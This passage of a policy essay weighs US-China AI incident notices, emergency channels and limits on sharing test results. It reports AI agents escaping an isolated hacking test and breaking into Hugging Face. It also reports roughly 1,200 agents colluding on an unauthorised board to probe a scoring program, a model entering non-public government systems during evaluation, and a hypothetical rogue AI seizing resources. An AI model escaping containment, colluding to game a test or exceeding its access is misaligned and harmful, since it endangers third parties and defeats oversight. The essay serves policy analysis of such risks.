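This list would exclude most of the material that makes joint testing dangerous. Long transcripts could be used for distillation, undisclosed software flaws are sensitive cybersecurity information, and the answer key to a test of a model's weapons knowledge would fall under national security. The same bill would instruct the Commerce Department to seek protection against distillation of American models.

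The list may not cover elicitation techniques. If a government tester discovers a prompt that makes many models better at programming, a Chinese developer could use it, even though the prompt may not belong to any company, help with distillation or contain a security secret. The list could also be too broad, because almost any good set of hard questions could help someone run a distillation campaign. A workable law would need to define these categories more precisely, or let an agency decide borderline cases quickly enough for scientists to keep talking.

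Liccardo has presented the bill as a matter of self-interest. "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them or agree with them," he said, comparing the situation to American talks with the Soviet Union. He also argued that technical work had to start before political leaders could negotiate usefully. Advocates of exclusion could accept the argument from self-interest and still doubt that technical work must come first, because the most useful information might leak during that work.

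The proposal does not appear to have reached a committee vote by the end of November 2026, and other AI bills had also stalled. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) described another Democrat's efforts in late November to get a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems passed before the session ended. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, so Liccardo and Kiley would have to reintroduce theirs. Liccardo's party will then control both chambers, which may help, but Trump could still veto the bill.

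### What an exchange of testing practices could contain

Scott Bessent's descriptions of the official talks have changed over the year. In May he told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site. That sounds mainly like protection against theft and misuse. In November he expected an exchange on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times also reported him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

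An exchange could serve that last purpose without revealing much. If a Chinese official tells American officials that a model has passed its tests, they need to know what the tests covered, how long they lasted and what would have counted as a failure. The table suggests what the two sides could explain about each stage of testing, and at what point an explanation would start to help a rival.

| Subject | Little use to a rival | Useful to a rival |
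|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | which dangers testers look for, and why | secret questions and answer keys on weapons |
| Effort | number of attempts, token limits, rules for when to stop | unpublished prompts and tools that raised the score |
| Containment | rules for keeping an agent off the live internet | known weaknesses in the testers' own network |
| Safeguards | how long experts attack them, how they grade the results | a working bypass for a model now in use |
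| Decisions | who receives the results, and what can delay a release | detailed results for a named unreleased model |

The items in the middle column would give American officials useful information. They could learn how China contains its models during tests, how long Chinese developers test them, and who can stop a release. China would learn the same about the United States, but much of that is already public.

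The security risk depends on the format of an exchange as well as its subject. Officials can clear a written document line by line before they send it, but specialists discussing a failed test or working in a shared laboratory could accidentally reveal an elicitation technique.

The two governments could begin with general procedures and demonstrate them on an old open-weight model. They could bar specialists from working on each other's current models and require approval before anyone shared an unpublished technique. These limits would exclude some of the most useful technical help but make the exchange easier to defend in Washington.

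Some opponents may accept all this and still fear that a modest exchange would create pressure for a deeper one. Chinese officials might ask for more at each meeting, and American officials might not want to spoil a summit by refusing. Governments can resist such pressure, as the State Department did when it kept the safety of the weapons themselves out of the nuclear exchanges of the 1990s. A written list of excluded subjects, like the one in the Liccardo-Kiley proposal, would give American negotiators a stated reason to refuse.

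## Incident definitions, notices and emergency channels

Testers exchange practices to try to catch dangerous models before release. The alert channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is for use after a model has done something dangerous. Neither side needs access to the other's models to send or receive a warning.

### Definitions, promises and channels

A warning system has three parts, and each requires a different kind of disclosure:

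- An agreed definition of an AI incident reveals nothing about any particular event. Negotiators only have to say which kinds of event worry them.
- A promise or legal duty to notify requires the sender to admit that an incident has happened and give some facts about it, perhaps before the public knows.
- A channel requires contact details for the officials on duty and a way to prove that a message is genuine. None of this information concerns AI models.

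A government can accept incident definitions, notices or emergency channels without accepting all three. Two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and never report one, or keep a telephone line open without promising to use it.

The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents and, in Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that this duty should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable. A notice to a rival government only has to provide the warning, so it could be much shorter than a report to a regulator. Beijing would not need to know, for example, which American engineer had made a mistake. The Act also lets companies send an incomplete first report and add the rest later, which would suit an emergency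 between governments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel but have published no definition of an incident, and Scott Bessent's descriptions of what would trigger a notice have varied. In September he described a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In a speech on 10 November he said that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

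These two descriptions cover different events. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published a scenario in which China learns that an AI system in a third country is behaving strangely, accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The September wording would cover a Chinese warning about this system, but the November wording would not, because the model is not Chinese. It is also unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model would still count as Chinese if criminals in another country had downloaded it and used it for an attack.

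Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had also not announced a date for the next exchange. In September they had separately promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, but it is not clear which line would carry a warning about a military AI system.

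Each government also has to find out about incidents in its own country, which may be harder than setting up the line. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline for doing so. The president's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks to the government, but it has no regulatory powers.

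China's government has more authority over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight of them. A Slovenian version of the same essay, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), adds that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes. These institutes cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs. A Chinese official on duty who wanted to warn Washington might therefore have no information to send.

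### Which events would count

The two governments first have to decide what they mean by AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* criticizes the use of the term in many US-China talks to cover everything from self-driving cars to face-swapping apps. The November wording covers only the most advanced models, but the governments still have to define "serious."

An incident definition limited to events that cause serious harm would keep the number of notices down but miss some useful warnings. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A definition based on harm might exclude that event, while one covering any unauthorised action on a real system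 would include it, along with the British institute's ten test runs in which agents targeted real people or organisations.

A rule based on threats to national security would be the most open to dispute, because each government would judge the threat for itself. The governments could instead require a notice when a model has acted without permission on a real system and its activity has reached, or could soon reach, systems in the other country. Officials could check both conditions without judging anyone's intent. This rule would exclude most small accidents, although officials could still disagree about what "could soon reach" means.

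### The Hugging Face attack as a sample notice

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

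METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

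China had a practical interest in this attack on an American company. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Chinese models are the basis for roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, so Chinese developers would have wanted to know whether the intruders had altered any files.

The table shows what an American notice could have contained on 20 July, if the channel had existed and OpenAI had told the government what it knew. The last two columns give a judgement about each field.

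| Field | Possible entry | Does the other side need it? | Does it help a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11–13 July | yes, to search its own records | very little |
| Systems affected | Hugging Face, and whether any stored models had changed | yes, to find out who is at risk | little, because the company had already disclosed the break-in |
| Whether the activity continues | attack over, company containing the agents | yes, to decide how urgently to act | very little |
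| Whether a state ordered it | no | yes, to avoid treating it as an attack by the US government | no |
| Cause | agents left a company's hacking test | in outline | somewhat, if it explains how the company's controls failed |
| Model abilities | can break into a real company's systems | only enough to prepare defences | yes, if it includes scores or the model's limits |
| Method of escape | got out of an isolated test environment | usually not | yes, if it gives working details |

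The first four fields would be enough for Chinese officials to check their own systems and rule out an American government operation. The sender could fill them in without describing how the model works. The last two fields contain most of the sensitive information, but a general phrase would usually suffice for each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses three categories that can help with this sorting: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The method of escape would reveal a vulnerability, and the model's abilities would reveal a dangerous capability. The group's examples of threat information include technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address the attackers used. A notice could include some of these signs, because they help defenders find an intruder without showing them how to build one.

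The method of escape can't always stay secret. If the agents had used an unrepaired flaw in software that Chinese hospitals also ran, leaving the flaw out of the notice would put those hospitals at risk. The sender could tell the software's maker first and advise China to disconnect the affected product until it was repaired. Even that advice would hint to hackers where to look, so officials would have to weigh the danger to the hospitals against that of helping an attacker.

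### What a notice reveals about the sender

Even a notice with every sensitive field blank can show how well the sender detects incidents. If Washington had reported the July attack on 20 July, Beijing would have learned that an American developer took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. A hacking unit could use that number to estimate how long an intrusion might go unnoticed.

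The sender can reduce this problem by giving the time of the attack but not the time of its discovery. The recipient could still use the date of the notice to infer an upper limit on how long discovery took. In this case the secret would not have lasted long, because OpenAI published its own account in August.

Warnings about the other side's models reveal more about a government's intelligence sources. If American officials told Beijing that a Chinese laboratory's agents had escaped, Chinese officials would ask how the Americans knew, and the answer might be an intercepted message or a spy. A government reporting on its own country's models can rely on company records, so Bessent's November wording would expose fewer sources. But it would leave out some of the incidents where a warning is most urgent, when the responsible government does not yet know what has happened.

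### Silence and false notices

A government could also use the channel to deceive. It could order a cyberattack and then report that a company's agents had escaped, or it could choose not to report a real accident.

How much a recipient can learn from a notice depends on how often it expects false ones. Suppose a foreign AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate American attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a notice after 90% of accidents and a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. If a notice arrives, their estimate of the chance that it was an accident should rise from 50% to 75%. If they instead expect false notices after 90% of attacks, their estimate should stay at 50%.

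Lying in a notice is riskier when the recipient can check the details. Chinese investigators could compare the stated time and systems with their own records, and they would trust later notices less if the first proved false. They could not easily check whether a state had given the order, which is what they would most want to know.

A missing notice can mislead even when nobody is lying. In the same example, if Chinese officials expect a notice after 90% of accidents and none arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to 12.5%. But in July OpenAI did not identify its agents until a week after the attack had ended. If they had attacked the power company instead, Beijing could have taken that week of silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate. A promise to notify is therefore dangerous if companies are slow to discover or report their own accidents. The governments could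 lower this risk by letting the recipient ask a question first and by accepting "we are still checking" as an answer.

China might also stay silent after a serious accident of its own. Kendra Schaefer, a Chinese technology policy analyst at the consultancy Trivium, discussed this on the Trivium China Podcast. The episode's argument is that Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information after a major security incident. American companies also have reasons to hide embarrassing accidents, although OpenAI did publish a report on this one.

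The United States would lose little by keeping the channel open even if China rarely used it. Washington could still use it to tell Beijing that an American accident was not an attack, and would benefit if Beijing believed the message. Washington could also decide case by case how much to disclose, so China would not automatically learn of many American failures while reporting few of its own.

### Calls that nobody answered

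The United States and China already have two publicly known emergency lines. According to Lawfare, they set up a hotline between Beijing and Washington in 1998 and added a telephone link between their militaries in 2008.

US officials have repeatedly had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that they could not get through in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The hotline was then about a year old. American diplomats also struggled to reach senior Chinese officials by phone in April 2001, after a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers.

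Chinese leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say, and taking the call would have required a senior official to respond at once, so a better telephone would not have solved these problems. A duty officer can read a written notice and pass it on while the leaders decide whether to reply, so an accident report could still be useful when nobody wants to talk. The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried text for a similar reason, to give leaders time to think.

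A written notice is less useful during an attack, when the two sides might have to agree quickly on which servers to disconnect and a message could go unanswered.

Several proposals therefore call for regular contact before any emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and national rules, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its working groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Including industry would be useful because a researcher quoted by Lim and Kok identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the official plan.

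Godek and Elmgren model the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Regular meetings might teach officials whom to call, but Beijing may not let those people answer. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

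Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, noted in early September that they had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Staff on a new channel could begin with a monthly test message and an occasional exercise about an invented accident. These would show whether anyone was on duty at night and whether both sides understood the form the same way, without revealing a real incident.

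Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that the channel would require the two governments only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other strategically first. He also wanted named contacts and a common way to classify incidents. This aim is more modest than reconciliation and fits the poor record of the existing hotlines better.

### How much of the security objection remains

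The security objection to joint testing applies only weakly to a short incident notice. A notice includes no transcripts or test questions and gives no access to a model, and the sender chooses every word. Many of the basic facts may also become public within weeks, as they did after the July attack.

The worry that a Chinese institute would pass on what it learned applies differently to incident warnings, because a warning is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it, including network defenders, AI developers and sometimes the armed forces. For example, Washington would want the Chinese military to read a warning that an American AI agent had escaped by accident.

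Some opponents of binding AI agreements accept this form of cooperation. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against any enforceable limits on AI but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American development. It still says officials should make sure the talks do not drift towards such limits.

The objection becomes somewhat stronger again after the first notice, because Chinese officials would reasonably want to know how the agents had escaped and whether it could happen again. A joint review, like the one Godek and Elmgren propose, could gradually reveal the model's abilities and the weaknesses of American test environments. The two governments could limit the review to facts needed to repair the damage and leave the rest to each country's investigators.

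Notices also come too late to replace testing. By the time OpenAI identified its agents in July, the attack had been over for a week, so even an immediate message to Beijing could not have stopped it. A channel might help China look for damage or prepare for a second attack, but neither government can learn from it whether the next model is safe to release.
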